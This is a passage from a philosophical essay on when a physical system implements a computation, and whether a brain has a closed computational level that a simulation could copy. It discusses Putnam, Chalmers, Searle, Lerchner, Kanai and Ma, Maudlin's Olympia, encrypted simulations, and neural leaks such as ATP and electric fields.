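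He takes this to show that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. From any starting state, each can follow only one path, which eventually repeats, whereas a person in a given state could go on in many ways depending on what happened next.

### Inputs and components

Requiring inputs and outputs only partly limits which systems implement an automaton. Putnam accepts that a rock can't implement an automaton with inputs and outputs, since it doesn't produce the outputs, but he claims that any system that gives the right outputs for each input does implement it. Chalmers finds this nearly correct, but the system also needs a dial and a memory of all its past inputs, so that each history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. We can then map each of those states to the state the automaton would have reached.

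The result has strange consequences. Suppose a program works out whether each number it receives is prime and then prints 0 regardless. A device that only prints 0 has the same inputs and outputs, so by this result it implements the prime-testing program if it also has a dial and keeps a list of its inputs. Similarly, any two people who would behave alike would have the same mental states as long as each carried a dial and a video camera, so functionalism would be almost the same as behaviourism.

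Chalmers's solution is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of values for separate components. The test becomes much harder to pass because the components can vary independently. If we change one component and leave the others alone, the whole system must still follow the rules. Giving each component its own memory of past inputs isn't enough to pass, because a component's next value usually depends on the other components too.

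To get around this, each component would have to record the complete previous state of all the components. With three components, each record would triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps it would be 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times its original length. With as many components as a brain has, the system would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of simulated life. Chalmers concedes that such a system is still logically possible and that his definition wrongly counts it as an implementation. He suggests also requiring a single uniform mechanism to underlie each transition, but leaves the details open.

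This also explains why Chalmers requires each component to have its own physical region. If a component could be any feature of the whole system, we could take any implementation of a simple automaton and define the components we needed, so the extra test would rule out nothing more. He suggests that a computer that moves data around in memory implements a larger automaton, which includes the pointers (stored addresses) that keep track of the data. A purely mathematical relation then connects the larger automaton to the one we care about.

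### Searle's wall

In 1990 Searle argued for much the same conclusion as Putnam, in less detail. He said that syntax, the formal arrangement of symbols, is not intrinsic to physics, because nothing in an object's physics makes one of its states a symbol. He claimed that even his wall is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, under the right interpretation.

The wall fails for the same reason as the rock, since its molecules would not have gone through the right states if someone had typed a different letter. Searle allowed that a stricter definition of computation might imply that the wall does not run WordStar. But he thought this would not solve the deeper problem that a state is a 1 or a 0 only because someone treats it as one, much as a piece of wood is a chair only because people sit on it.

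Chalmers grants that computational descriptions are relative to an observer in a weak sense, since most systems implement several automata and an observer can choose which one to mention. But the observer doesn't decide whether the chosen description is true. An automaton's definition also doesn't require its states to be symbols of anything. It specifies only which states follow which, and a physical system can satisfy that without anyone interpreting it.

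### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026), Lerchner gives an argument that doesn't depend on rocks or walls. He concludes that running a program could not make any AI system conscious, although an artificial system's physical make-up might.

His first premise is the standard definition of implementation as a mapping from physical states to abstract ones. Chalmers would accept this as a start, but he adds conditions about what the system would have done in other states.

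Lerchner's second premise is that the abstract states are concepts, such as red or pain, and that a concept exists only in a creature that has extracted it from many experiences. Clustering programs also find what many examples have in common, but he replies that a cluster of red examples is only an address in a space of data unless an experience of red anchors it. This may be true of concepts, but the states of an automaton don't have to be concepts. A simulated neuron's state is fixed by what leads to it and what it leads to. We need concepts to describe that state, just as we need the concept of mass to describe a stone's mass, but the stone would have that mass even if nobody had the concept.

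Third, Lerchner claims that physics never supplies an alphabet. He accepts that a transistor settles into stable states, which he calls discretization. But he says that treating 2.0 and 2.1 volts as the same symbol is a further act, alphabetization, which only an experiencing agent, the "mapmaker", can perform. Designers do choose the thresholds in a chip, but once the chip exists, the next transistor either responds in the same way to both voltages or it doesn't, and this would remain so if all the designers died. The closure of a level is a physical fact of this kind. Cells have no designer, yet they translate several triplets of RNA bases into the same amino acid, and they did this long before there were animals to interpret them.

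Lerchner could answer that the cell is only discretizing, and that we are the ones who call it a code. A functionalist can accept his use of "computation" and still say that experience depends on discretization with the right causal pattern. Ma and Kanai (2026) accept something like this in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, where they say that readers who reserve "computation" for symbols that someone interprets may prefer to treat the paper's view as a related but distinct position.

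Lerchner's account of the mapmaker also creates a difficulty for his third premise. To avoid putting a little reader inside the brain, he says the mapmaker is the whole organism, whose metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states without choosing where to divide it. If a living body can do this, he needs to explain why a circuit can't. That explanation would have to come from a theory of life or experience, but he says his argument doesn't need a complete theory of consciousness.

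Lerchner supports the third premise with a puzzle about a melody. A device steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. Read with one key, the sequence is a tune; with another, the same tune backwards; with a third, a stream of stock prices. Nothing in the voltages favours one reading over the others. Ma and Kanai reply that this kind of argument can establish a local claim about labels, but that Lerchner needs a further premise to conclude that computation presupposes consciousness. The example also describes only a single run, as Putnam's rock example does. What the device would do if one of its voltages were changed depends on a pattern of causes that is the same whether we hear music or read prices.

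Lerchner uses these premises to reverse the usual order of explanation. Functionalists go from physics to computation and then to consciousness. Lerchner goes from physics to consciousness, then to concepts, and then to computation, so on his account explaining consciousness by computation would be circular. This objection depends on the second and third premises, and it fails if a physical system can have computational states that no one has conceived of.

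Lerchner also argues that what a computer's symbols stand for has no effect on what it does, since a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because something hurts. But a neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner holds that experience in a brain is part of the physical process and shares its causal power, and a functionalist can say the same about experience in a chip. They disagree about which physical features make up an experience, and the nature of symbols doesn't settle that.

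Lerchner also answers several objections in advance. One is that neural networks escape his argument because they use continuous vectors instead of symbols. He replies that computers store vectors as floating-point numbers, which come from a finite alphabet, and that even the angles of an analogue clock need someone to read them as times. Another is that a robot's symbols would get their meaning from its cameras and limbs. He agrees that sensors can link symbols to things in the world, but says that the controller still only manipulates numbers, just as a weather model with live data doesn't become the atmosphere. He answers Chalmers's fading qualia argument by saying that chips which copy only a neuron's firing remove the metabolism that experience requires. That reply describes the outcome Chalmers finds implausible, but it doesn't explain how Joe could be so wrong about his own headache.

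Another reply to Lerchner appeals to mechanistic accounts of computation, which treat it as a feature of organised physical parts and not of interpretations. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that this doesn't help. If a brain and a chip perform the same computation, they say, the computation must be an abstract type that both belong to, and someone has to decide which systems belong to it. They are right that the computation is an abstract type, but membership in a type doesn't have to depend on anyone's decision. Hurricanes are a type too, and a storm is a hurricane whether or not anyone classifies it as one. Bishop and Nasuto's stronger point is that a good match between a model and a mechanism doesn't show that anything matters to the mechanism itself. They think that a system can be conscious only if things matter to it, and that things matter only to a system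 that maintains its own existence. This argument would apply even if computation were entirely objective.

### Partitions that belong to the system

Kanai and Ma try to say exactly when the states of a computation belong to the machine. They distinguish implementing a computation from intrinsically realising it, which also requires the groupings in the mapping to be real distinctions in the system. A grouping, or partition, is intrinsic if it meets five conditions:

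- Physical processes inside the system produce the changes from one group to another.
- Interventions on the system change its states and readouts in a lawful way.
- Renaming the states consistently makes no difference to the structure.
- Each state's causal role identifies it, whatever anyone takes it to mean.
- The level is closed, given the interventions and inputs.

The rock fails because prodding it doesn't produce the changes that the automaton's rules predict.

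They illustrate the idea with a tiny machine that has two variables, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and an input *u*. At each step, the next *x* is the current *y*, and the next *y* is *x* XOR *u*, which is 1 if exactly one of *x* and *u* is 1. An outside observer sees only *x*. In a recurrent version, two physical registers hold *x* and *y*, and the circuit overwrites them at each step. Suppose it starts with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 and receives the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0. The last column of the table shows what happens if someone sets *y* to 0 at step 1.

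| Step | Input *u* | *x*, *y* if left alone | *x*, *y* if someone sets *y* to 0 at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | – | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The change in *y* reaches *x* at step 2, returns to *y* at step 3, and reaches *x* again at step 4. The output changes from 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.

A lookup table can produce the same outputs without doing any of this. It stores the correct output for every possible history of inputs, which takes 31 entries for a run of this length. Nothing in it corresponds to *y*, so no one can set *y* to 0. Changing the entry for the history "1, 0" would alter the output at step 2 but not at step 4, because the entries don't affect one another. To imitate the intervention for every way the inputs might continue, someone would have to work out and rewrite ten entries,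 whereas the recurrent machine needs a change to only one register.

Kanai and Ma therefore count the recurrent machine as realising the structure, and the table as only matching the machine's behaviour. They would also count a table as realising the structure if it had a stable part that played the role of *y*, although it would no longer be a table in the usual sense. They don't claim that the recurrent machine is conscious, or that a lasting part like the *y* register matters to consciousness.

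The example also shows that some freedom in choosing labels is harmless. If we swap the names 0 and 1 in both registers and leave the input alone, the same rule still describes the machine. Lerchner is right that nothing in the voltages makes one of them "really" 1, but the structure doesn't depend on which voltage we call 1.

Kanai and Ma's account relies heavily on what counts as "admissible", because the states we can distinguish depend on which interventions and readouts we allow. If we allow only ordinary inputs and outputs, the table and the recurrent machine are equivalent. If we allow every physical measurement, the structure becomes so detailed that no computer could share it with a brain. Kanai and Ma say the system's own organisation determines what is admissible, but they don't give a procedure for finding out.

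### What the preservation theorem proves

Their main result is that if one system intrinsically realises the structure of another, the two have the same properties relevant to consciousness. This applies to simulations too. They assume that consciousness depends only on intrinsic causal-computational structure, so systems with the same structure don't differ in consciousness. They define realisation as having the same structure. The result follows directly, and they acknowledge that they designed the definitions to have this effect.

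The theorem shows that being a simulation is not in itself a reason to deny that something is conscious, so a critic has to name something the simulation lacks. The theorem assumes, but doesn't show, that consciousness depends on such a structure, and it doesn't show that any real computer has the structure of a brain. Someone who thinks consciousness requires metabolism can reject the assumption, or can add metabolism to the structure, in which case an ordinary simulation lacks that structure.

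Real brains are too noisy for an exact match, so Kanai and Ma also offer an approximate version. If the structures of two systems differ by less than ε, and consciousness changes by at most *L* times the change in structure, then the two systems differ in consciousness by less than *L*ε. The usefulness of this bound depends on how both differences are measured, and nobody knows how to measure either one for a brain. The formal construction covers only deterministic systems that have finitely many states and change in discrete steps. Kanai and Ma leave its extension to continuous and random processes as an open problem.

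### Olympia

Chalmers, like Kanai and Ma, appeals to what a machine would have done in other circumstances. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin described a machine, Olympia, meant to show that this can't matter to experience. His argument starts with a recording of every step in one run of a program that supposedly produces consciousness. Olympia is a row of water troughs with an arm that travels along it, filling and emptying the troughs in a fixed order that reproduces the recorded steps. On its own, Olympia only replays the recording. Maudlin then connects each trough to a complete, ordinary machine for running the program, which would take over if the trough were ever in an unexpected state. This never happens on the recorded run, so all the spare machines stay idle.

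With the spare machines connected, the whole device would respond correctly to any input, so it seems to run the program. If someone jams the spare machines, it no longer does, but the arm and the water still move in exactly the same way. If consciousness comes from running the program, then jamming machinery that never moves takes the consciousness away. Maudlin found this unacceptable because he thought a system's experience over a period should depend on what physically happens in it during that period.

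One response is to stop requiring counterfactuals. But Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that, over a limited time, every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton running its program. This claim is weaker than Putnam's full conclusion, which Bishop doesn't defend against Chalmers. Still, if a trace is enough for experience, then rocks are conscious, so a functionalist needs to explain why counterfactuals matter without making idle machinery the deciding factor.

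Eric Barnes argued in 1991 that the problem lies in Olympia's causal history. In an ordinary computer, the input and the earlier states cause the later ones. Olympia's arm would empty the fifth trough whatever the first four contained, so he concluded that the sequence isn't a computation even when the spare machines are connected. Colin Klein argued in 2008 that implementation depends on the dispositions of the material that actually changes. On his view, a system can run a program for some inputs and not others, so it can run the program on the present input without machinery for handling the others.

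Kanai and Ma place their answer in this family. They require each counterfactual to depend on a part that is active in producing the system's present state. The *y* register meets this requirement because the machine reads and writes it at every step. Olympia's idle parts do not, so connecting or jamming them makes no difference. Kanai and Ma give the arm as the idle part, although in Maudlin's story the arm performs all the activity. Their answer still holds if we apply it to the spare machines instead.

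This requirement also raises a problem. In the two-variable machine, every register is active at every step, but in a brain many neurons are silent at any moment, and a large program may have routines it hardly ever uses. A silent neuron sometimes contributes by being silent, because its neighbours would have behaved differently if it had fired. But if a pathway really has no effect during some second of experience, the requirement implies that cutting it for that second changes nothing, and Maudlin would agree. But Kanai and Ma's definition of sameness requires two systems to respond alike to all relevant interventions, including those that would activate the unused pathway. They don't specify the period over which a part must be active to count, and their account needs this.

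### A simulation that nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption gives a harder test of these definitions. It allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are encrypted bits, the computer can apply an operation to them that yields a new encrypted bit, and decrypting the result gives the same answer as decrypting *c*₁ and *c*₂ first and then applying a logic gate:

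Dec(Eval(*c*₁, *c*₂)) = *g*(Dec(*c*₁), Dec(*c*₂)).

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, among others, has asked what we should think about a brain simulation that runs this way. Suppose the simulation includes a room for the person to live in, and someone destroys the only decryption key. The computer's memory then looks like random noise to anyone who inspects it, and no one can feasibly find out what the simulated person sees or says.

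Destroying the key left no one able to describe this computation. If a computation needs a describer, the machine then stopped computing, which would be an odd conclusion because nothing in the machine changed. Lerchner might treat the case as an example of what he thinks is true of all computers, that their states mean something only to someone with the key.

However, decryption is very different from Putnam's mapping. Someone can specify it before the simulation starts, and it works for every state the program could reach, not just those on one run. The equation has the same form as the test for a closed level, with decryption as the coarse-graining. The simulation also seems to pass Chalmers's tests. Each bit of the simulated brain has its own encrypted counterpart, which can have its own place in memory. If one counterpart had been different, later ones would have differed in the way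 the program requires. Few parts are idle, because a machine that can't read its data can't skip steps that turn out not to matter.

Kanai and Ma's test gives a less clear result. In some encryption schemes, anyone can use a public key to encrypt a 0 or a 1, but only the private key can decrypt them. We could therefore set a simulated neuron to "firing", and the change would spread through the network correctly, but we couldn't observe it without the private key. Whether the simulation passes depends on whether decrypted values are admissible readouts. They affect later decrypted values but nothing else about the machine, such as which operations it performs or when, because otherwise the encryption wouldn't be secure. Kanai and Ma's definition doesn't mention how hard a partition is to find, so it gives no clear reason to exclude the one defined by decryption. If we did exclude it for being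 too hard to find, whether someone was conscious could depend on our ability to break the encryption.

Aaronson suggests a useful test in a 2011 essay, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. He discusses the claim that a waterfall can play chess if we interpret its motion in the right way, and asks how much of the computation the interpretation does. To translate the waterfall's motion into good chess moves, we would have to work out the moves ourselves, so we wouldn't need the waterfall. The rock fails the same test, because we can't write down its mapping without first running the program. But the key to the encrypted simulation is short, and someone can choose it without simulating anything. A person with the key but no machine would have no idea what the simulated brain was doing. The machine does the computation, so a functionalist who denies that the rock runs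 the program should probably accept that the encrypted brain is running, even if it seems strange that its subject would be hidden from everyone else.

### When several mappings are real

These tests rule out the rock, the wall and a bare replay, but they often leave more than one computation in the same machine. A standard example is a gate that uses low, middle and high voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. We can divide the voltages into 0 and 1 in two ways.

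| Input voltages | Output voltage | If middle counts as 0 | If middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

With the first grouping, the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. With the second, it computes OR. Both groupings are closed and hold for every input. Kanai and Ma would say that AND and OR have the same structure, since swapping the names 0 and 1 turns one into the other. But the two groupings divide the voltages in different places, so in a network of these gates the same wire can be at 0 in one computation and 1 in the other. The two computations can therefore go through different sequences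 of states at the same time.

Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once, so if computation is sufficient for a mind, the system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts this possibility. He would expect two minds in a large computer running two AI programs, and he suggests that we attribute a mind to a system together with an automaton, not to the system alone.

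The layers of an ordinary computer raise the same issue. In the Python machine, the transistors, machine instructions, interpreter and simulated neurons each have states that respond lawfully to interventions, and each level is closed to a good approximation. None of them is an arbitrary reading. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that a system can have several intrinsic partitions at different grains and that their conditions don't select one. Their theorem applies only after we have fixed the grain, so we can't use it to determine whether the simulated neurons matter more than the transistors, or whether only one of these levels matters.

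## Whether the brain has a software level to copy

Even if there is an objective fact about which programs a machine runs, the brain might not be running one. Several neuroscientists and philosophers argue that a brain, unlike a computer, has no closed level between its behaviour and its physics. If they are right, a simulation of the neurons would leave out things that affect what the neurons do next, and there would be no program for another machine to run.

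Euan McLean (2024) frames this argument around three conditions in *Is the mind a program?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A program that recreates a person's experience must describe their brain at a level simple enough for a computer on Earth to simulate in real time. That level must also be closed, apart from a limited stream of inputs such as sights and sounds, and include everything in the brain that affects experience. McLean doubts that any level meets all three conditions, because each detail added to close a level makes it less simple. He starts with the neuron doctrine, the idea that patterns of neuron firing are all that matters to the mind. He considers this level simple enough, estimating that an artificial network with about 10¹⁵ parameters could capture it, but he thinks it isn't closed.

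### How engineers keep levels apart

The levels of a computer are closed because its components discard detail at every step. Suppose each logic gate puts out either 0.05 or 0.95 volts, and treats any input below 0.3 volts as a 0 and any input above 0.7 volts as a 1. Noise can shift a signal by almost a quarter of a volt between gates, and the next gate will still put out a clean 0.05 or 0.95 volts. Each gate removes the noise in its input, so the noise doesn't build up as the signal passes through millions of gates.

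A clock does the same for time. Signals reach a gate at slightly different times, because some wires are longer and heat slows some parts of the chip. The chip waits for a tick before it reads them, and the ticks are far enough apart for the slowest signal to settle. Error correction deals with the faults that remain. The simplest method is to store each bit three times and take the majority. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of flipping, the majority is wrong about three times in a million.

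These precautions use energy. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) calls the kind of computation they make possible "immortal", a term from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, because the software can outlast any machine that runs it. A mortal computation can't be separated from its hardware, so it ends when the hardware fails.

Seth also describes what can happen when nobody enforces the levels. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. Someone who copied only the circuit diagram would have missed part of what made these chips work.

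### Where neural levels leak

Neurons have something like a gate's threshold. When a neuron's voltage rises far enough, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that keeps its full size as it travels to other cells. Firing would be a closed level if the present spikes and the wiring were enough to determine the next spikes, or their probabilities, but there is good evidence that they are not.

Neurons receive most of their inputs on branching fibres called dendrites. Simple models add up these inputs regardless of branch, but dendrites can produce electrical spikes of their own, so an input's effect depends partly on where it arrives. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. They needed networks with five to eight layers. When they removed one type of receptor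 that contributes to dendritic spikes from the neuron model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

Some chemical signals don't follow the brain's wiring. Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, which many neurons use as a signal. It diffuses freely through cell membranes, so it can affect nearby cells that have no synapse with the one that released it. Dopamine and noradrenaline also act over large areas of the brain.

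Neurons also affect one another through electric fields. In 2011, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues applied weak fields to slices of rat cortex and found that the fields shifted a neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt. A resting neuron's voltage typically has to rise by more than ten millivolts for it to fire. Even so, fields oscillating at under eight cycles a second strongly influenced when neurons fired.

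In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives such timing a central role. He draws on the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, who thinks that both cognition and experience depend on spikes together with large-scale electrical oscillations. The oscillations make spikes more or less likely, and the spikes alter the oscillations. A neuron may act as part of one group of cells if it fires at one moment and as part of another if it fires slightly later. Godfrey-Smith admits that the details may be wrong, but he would bet on this picture.

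Metabolism leaks into firing by several routes. McLean quotes Cao's account of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy:

- Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, send out waves of calcium that modulate the activity of neurons, and these waves spread by means of ATP.
- Outside cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and seems to be a main cause of the pressure to sleep.
- Inside neurons, ATP is a source of cyclic AMP, which can change a neuron's response to the next stimulus in less than a second.

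Seth also cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, which suggests that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. If so, two neurons with the same inputs and voltage might behave differently because one contains more of these compounds.

McLean concedes that any one of these mechanisms may not matter much to the mind, but his argument relies on there being so many. If there were twenty candidates, each with an independent 10% chance of mattering, the chance that at least one did would be 88%. A commenter, Rafael Harth, replies that a mechanism needs to play a major computational role, and that leaving out fluctuations in ATP might only remove a source of error. Another commenter argues that molecular events affect experience, since people can sometimes detect a single photon. But a photon is an input, and the eye amplifies it into ordinary neural signals,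 so a closed level could register it without including the chemistry of the rest of the brain.

### Whether evolution would separate the levels

Cao argues that we should expect evolution to produce tangled levels. As Seth reports, she draws on William Wimsatt's idea of generative entrenchment, in which later features of an organism come to depend on earlier ones, including arbitrary ones. Over time, other parts come to rely on so many of a part's side effects that little else could replace it. McLean compares natural selection to a hurried programmer who adds each feature by changing a few lines all over the existing code. He also sees no reason for evolution to keep the levels separate, since a brain never has to download another brain's software. Closely matching hardware to software saves energy, and he cites neuromorphic computers, whose circuits resemble neural tissue, as up to 10,000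 times as efficient as ordinary processors.

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru build a theory of consciousness on a similar idea. Research in Estonia's *Biological computation* (2026) presents their theory, biological computationalism, as a third option besides computational functionalism and the view that consciousness is inseparable from living tissue. They think the brain computes, but that its physical and energetic properties are part of the computation. The summary in Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* lists two features that Milinkovic and Aru think allow brains to support consciousness. First, a brain's processing can't be divided into separate scales, which they explain as a way of saving energy. Second, the brain combines discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in the fluid inside and around its cells.

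Seth argues from the same point about energy that brains are too efficient to perform immortal computations. He thinks that if they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal. In 2024, Johannes Kleiner used a formal proof to argue that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one.

Energy constraints can also favour closed levels, however. Rosas and colleagues point out that an organism has to control itself and its surroundings, and that some things are much easier to control than others. It is almost impossible to change the momentum of one chosen molecule in a glass of water but easy to warm the whole glass. If a large-scale level is closed, an organism can steer it by acting at that scale and ignoring the molecules, which takes far less energy than tracking them.

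In the point about downloading, McLean also overlooks a reason for brains to be insensitive to their hardware. A brain doesn't move to another body, but its own parts change constantly. Its cells replace worn-out proteins, its temperature rises in a fever, and some of its neurons die. An animal would soon lose its memories and skills if they depended on the exact state of all this material.

### What the brain tolerates

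Minds seem to survive a good deal of interference with the brain's details. Caffeine blocks adenosine receptors, which disrupts one of Cao's routes from ATP to firing, but the drinker remains the same person, only slightly more alert. Seth Herd, who had spent 23 years in computational neuroscience, replied to McLean that if consciousness required all the brain's complex interactions, a magnetic field would knock us out. Patients stay conscious in hospital MRI scanners, whose fields are commonly tens of thousands of times stronger than the Earth's. For some heart operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. When it restarts, the patient usually still has their memories and personality, so these can't depend on uninterrupted oscillations.

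Coarse descriptions of neural activity can also predict behaviour well. In 2021 Francis Willett and colleagues recorded from 192 electrodes in the motor cortex of a paralysed man while he imagined writing by hand. A computer used the electrode signals, without any information about the cells' chemistry, to identify 90 characters a minute with about 94% accuracy. Cochlear implants go further and replace part of the nervous system, using about 20 electrodes in place of some 3,500 sensory cells in the ear. Many users can follow speech, although they often say that voices sound strange at first.

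This evidence has limits. The implant replaces a part of the ear that supplies signals to the brain, and experience probably doesn't arise there. Willett's system read what the man was trying to write from his neural activity. It didn't predict how that activity would continue, which is what closure requires. Drugs provide evidence on both sides. An anaesthetic can abolish experience by acting on a few kinds of molecule in the membranes of neurons, but a defender of the neuron doctrine can reply that it does so by changing how neurons fire and communicate, so a model of neurons could include the drug's effects without including the drug.

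In another comment on McLean's post, Steven Byrnes argues that exact prediction is the wrong standard. Suppose a building manager secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to set the heating to 20°C or 20.1°C. The difference slightly changes the temperature of a tenant's brain, which changes when a few synapses release their chemicals, and in time the tenant has a completely different train of thought. Nobody would say that the coin decided which person was in the flat, or what kind of consciousness they had. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, says his laptop has a wiring fault that affects its behaviour, but no abstract model of the laptop would include it. McLean accepts that closure comes in degrees, but thinks the brain has less of it than people assume.

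The kind of leak therefore matters for a simulation, as well as its size. In the leaky four-state example, a system in coarse state A had a 0.7 or a 0.3 chance of staying there, depending on whether its hidden state was a1 or a2. Suppose the hidden state is chosen afresh at random at every step, with equal odds. Someone who could see it would still make better predictions, so the level still leaks. But a simulation that ignored the hidden state and tossed a fair coin to decide whether the system stays in A would produce the same possible histories, with the same frequencies. If the hidden state persists from one step to the next, the coin no longer works, because the system's past affects its future in a way that the simulation misses.

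Leaks in the brain are probably of both kinds. Random numbers might be able to replace the exact moment at which a synapse releases a packet of transmitter. But adenosine builds up over a whole day, and a simulation without adenosine, or something that did the same job, would never get sleepy.

### What a test of the brain would involve

Rosas and colleagues turn the question of whether a natural system has something like software into a mathematical test. Let X be the detailed process, such as the chemistry of some tissue, and let Z be the coarse one, such as its pattern of spikes. The test compares two imaginary machines. To build one, we sort all possible histories of X into groups, putting two histories together if they give the same predictions about the future of Z. Rosas and colleagues call this the υ-machine (upsilon-machine), and its states are all the distinctions in the detailed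 process that matter to the coarse one. To build the other, the ε-machine (epsilon-machine), we sort the histories of Z in the same way, using only what is visible at the coarse level. The level is causally closed if the states of the two machines correspond one to one. An equivalent test uses information:

*I*(past of Z; future of Z) = *I*(past of X; future of Z),

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing tells us about the other. If the right-hand side is larger, the difference is the size of the leak.

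Their most relevant example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each neuron is either on or off. The network stores patterns in its connections, and when it starts near one of the patterns it tends to settle into it. Suppose 100 neurons store two patterns, *p* and *q*, each of which specifies whether every neuron should be on (+1) or off (−1). The coarse description consists of two overlaps, *Z*ₚ and *Z*_q. Each is the fraction of neurons that currently match the pattern minus the fraction that don't. Because of how the network sets its connections, the total input to neuron *j* is

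*h*ⱼ = *p*ⱼ*Z*ₚ + *q*ⱼ*Z*_q.

If 80 neurons match *p* and 60 match *q*, the overlaps are 0.6 and 0.2. A neuron that is on in both patterns receives an input of 0.8, and one that is on in *p* alone receives 0.4. With moderate noise, their chances of being on at the next step are about 96% and 83%. If the patterns agree on half of the neurons, about 5 × 10¹⁸ arrangements of firing neurons have these overlaps, and each neuron's chance of being on next is the same in all of them. The overlaps are therefore a closed level, and recall takes place at that level regardless of which individual neurons are firing.

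This shows that a network of neurons can have something like software, but only if the connections have exactly the right strengths. If we add one stray connection, the neuron that receives it will respond to whether one particular neighbour is on, which we can't work out from the overlaps. The model illustrates how a level above neurons could be closed, but its neurons have no chemistry, so it doesn't show whether neurons themselves are a closed level above their molecules.

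Nobody is close to being able to run the full test on a brain. Researchers would have to record the coarse and detailed processes at the same time, and nobody can record every spike in a human brain, let alone the underlying chemistry. Even 20 neurons that are each on or off have 2²⁰⁰ possible histories over ten time steps. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that estimating such large machines from data is the main practical obstacle. They also assume that a system's statistics stay the same over time, but learning changes a brain's statistics. Researchers would also need to know which coarse level to test. Even ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so failing to find a closed level among the groupings tried wouldn't show that none exists.

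Measuring one leak at a time is more realistic. An experimenter could keep the inputs to some neurons constant, vary the amount of adenosine around them, and measure how much knowing that amount improves predictions of their firing. Seth also expects measures of closure to help establish how far we can separate neural activity from the detail beneath it. A large improvement in prediction would show that the level leaks, but finding no improvement would rule out a leak only for the chemical tested. Neither result would show whether experience depends on that level.

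### Simulating at a finer level

The obvious reply to evidence of leaks is to simulate whatever is leaking. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance allows this, because it requires a fine enough level of detail, which need not be the level of neurons. Many of the known leaks have a fairly simple remedy, at least in outline.

| Missing from a model of spikes and wiring | What a simulation could add | What might still leak |
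|---|---|---|
| Spikes in dendrites | Several simple units for each neuron | Changes in the branches as the brain learns |
| Nitric oxide and dopamine | The concentration in each small block of tissue | Differences within a block |
| Electric fields | A field calculated from the neurons' currents | The exact shape and resistance of the tissue |
| ATP and adenosine | An energy level for each cell or region | Fast, local fluctuations |
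| Protective spikes | A measure of the waste in each cell | The reactions that produce the waste |

Herd suggests the remedy for dendrites and sees no reason to model them in anything like molecular detail. The finding that a network of five to eight layers can imitate a cortical neuron supports his view, because such a network is complicated but does not model molecules.

McLean answers that each remedy creates new leaks. The spread of ATP depends on temperature, electric fields and ion channels, so a simulation that includes ATP has to include those too, along with whatever they depend on. He is right that nothing guarantees a convenient place to stop, but the leaks may shrink, or come to resemble random noise, long before the simulation reaches the level of individual atoms. How detailed it has to be is an empirical question, and the answer largely determines the resources uploading would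 require.

Cao's example of nitric oxide is more of a problem for replacing neurons one by one than for simulating a whole brain. A chip among living neurons would have to detect the gas all over the surface of the cell it replaced, while a complete simulation would only have to calculate the gas's concentration. Seth doubts that even this is feasible, because there would be so many places to keep track of. But if it were enough to track one concentration for each block of tissue 10 micrometres across, a human brain would contain about 10¹² blocks, a thousandth of the number of parameters that McLean allows for the neurons. With blocks of one micrometre, there would be about 10¹⁵, roughly the same as McLean's number.

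Leaks do weaken the fading qualia argument, which assumes that chips could replace neurons without changing behaviour. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is unrealistic because a chip's timing would differ from a neuron's by at least a millisecond here and there, which would affect the person's movements. He sees no reason to expect experience to stay the same if behaviour changes. He also thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate is ill-defined, because there are only degrees of similarity.

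However, Chalmers's argument doesn't require the chips to be perfect copies. If Joe's hand moves a millimetre further than before but he still calmly describes a bright red uniform, he is just as wrong about his faded experience as in the original story. For his objection to work, Godfrey-Smith would need the chips to change what Joe believes and says about his experiences. Poor copies might well do so, but then the fading would no longer be hidden.

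### No coarse program, or no program at all

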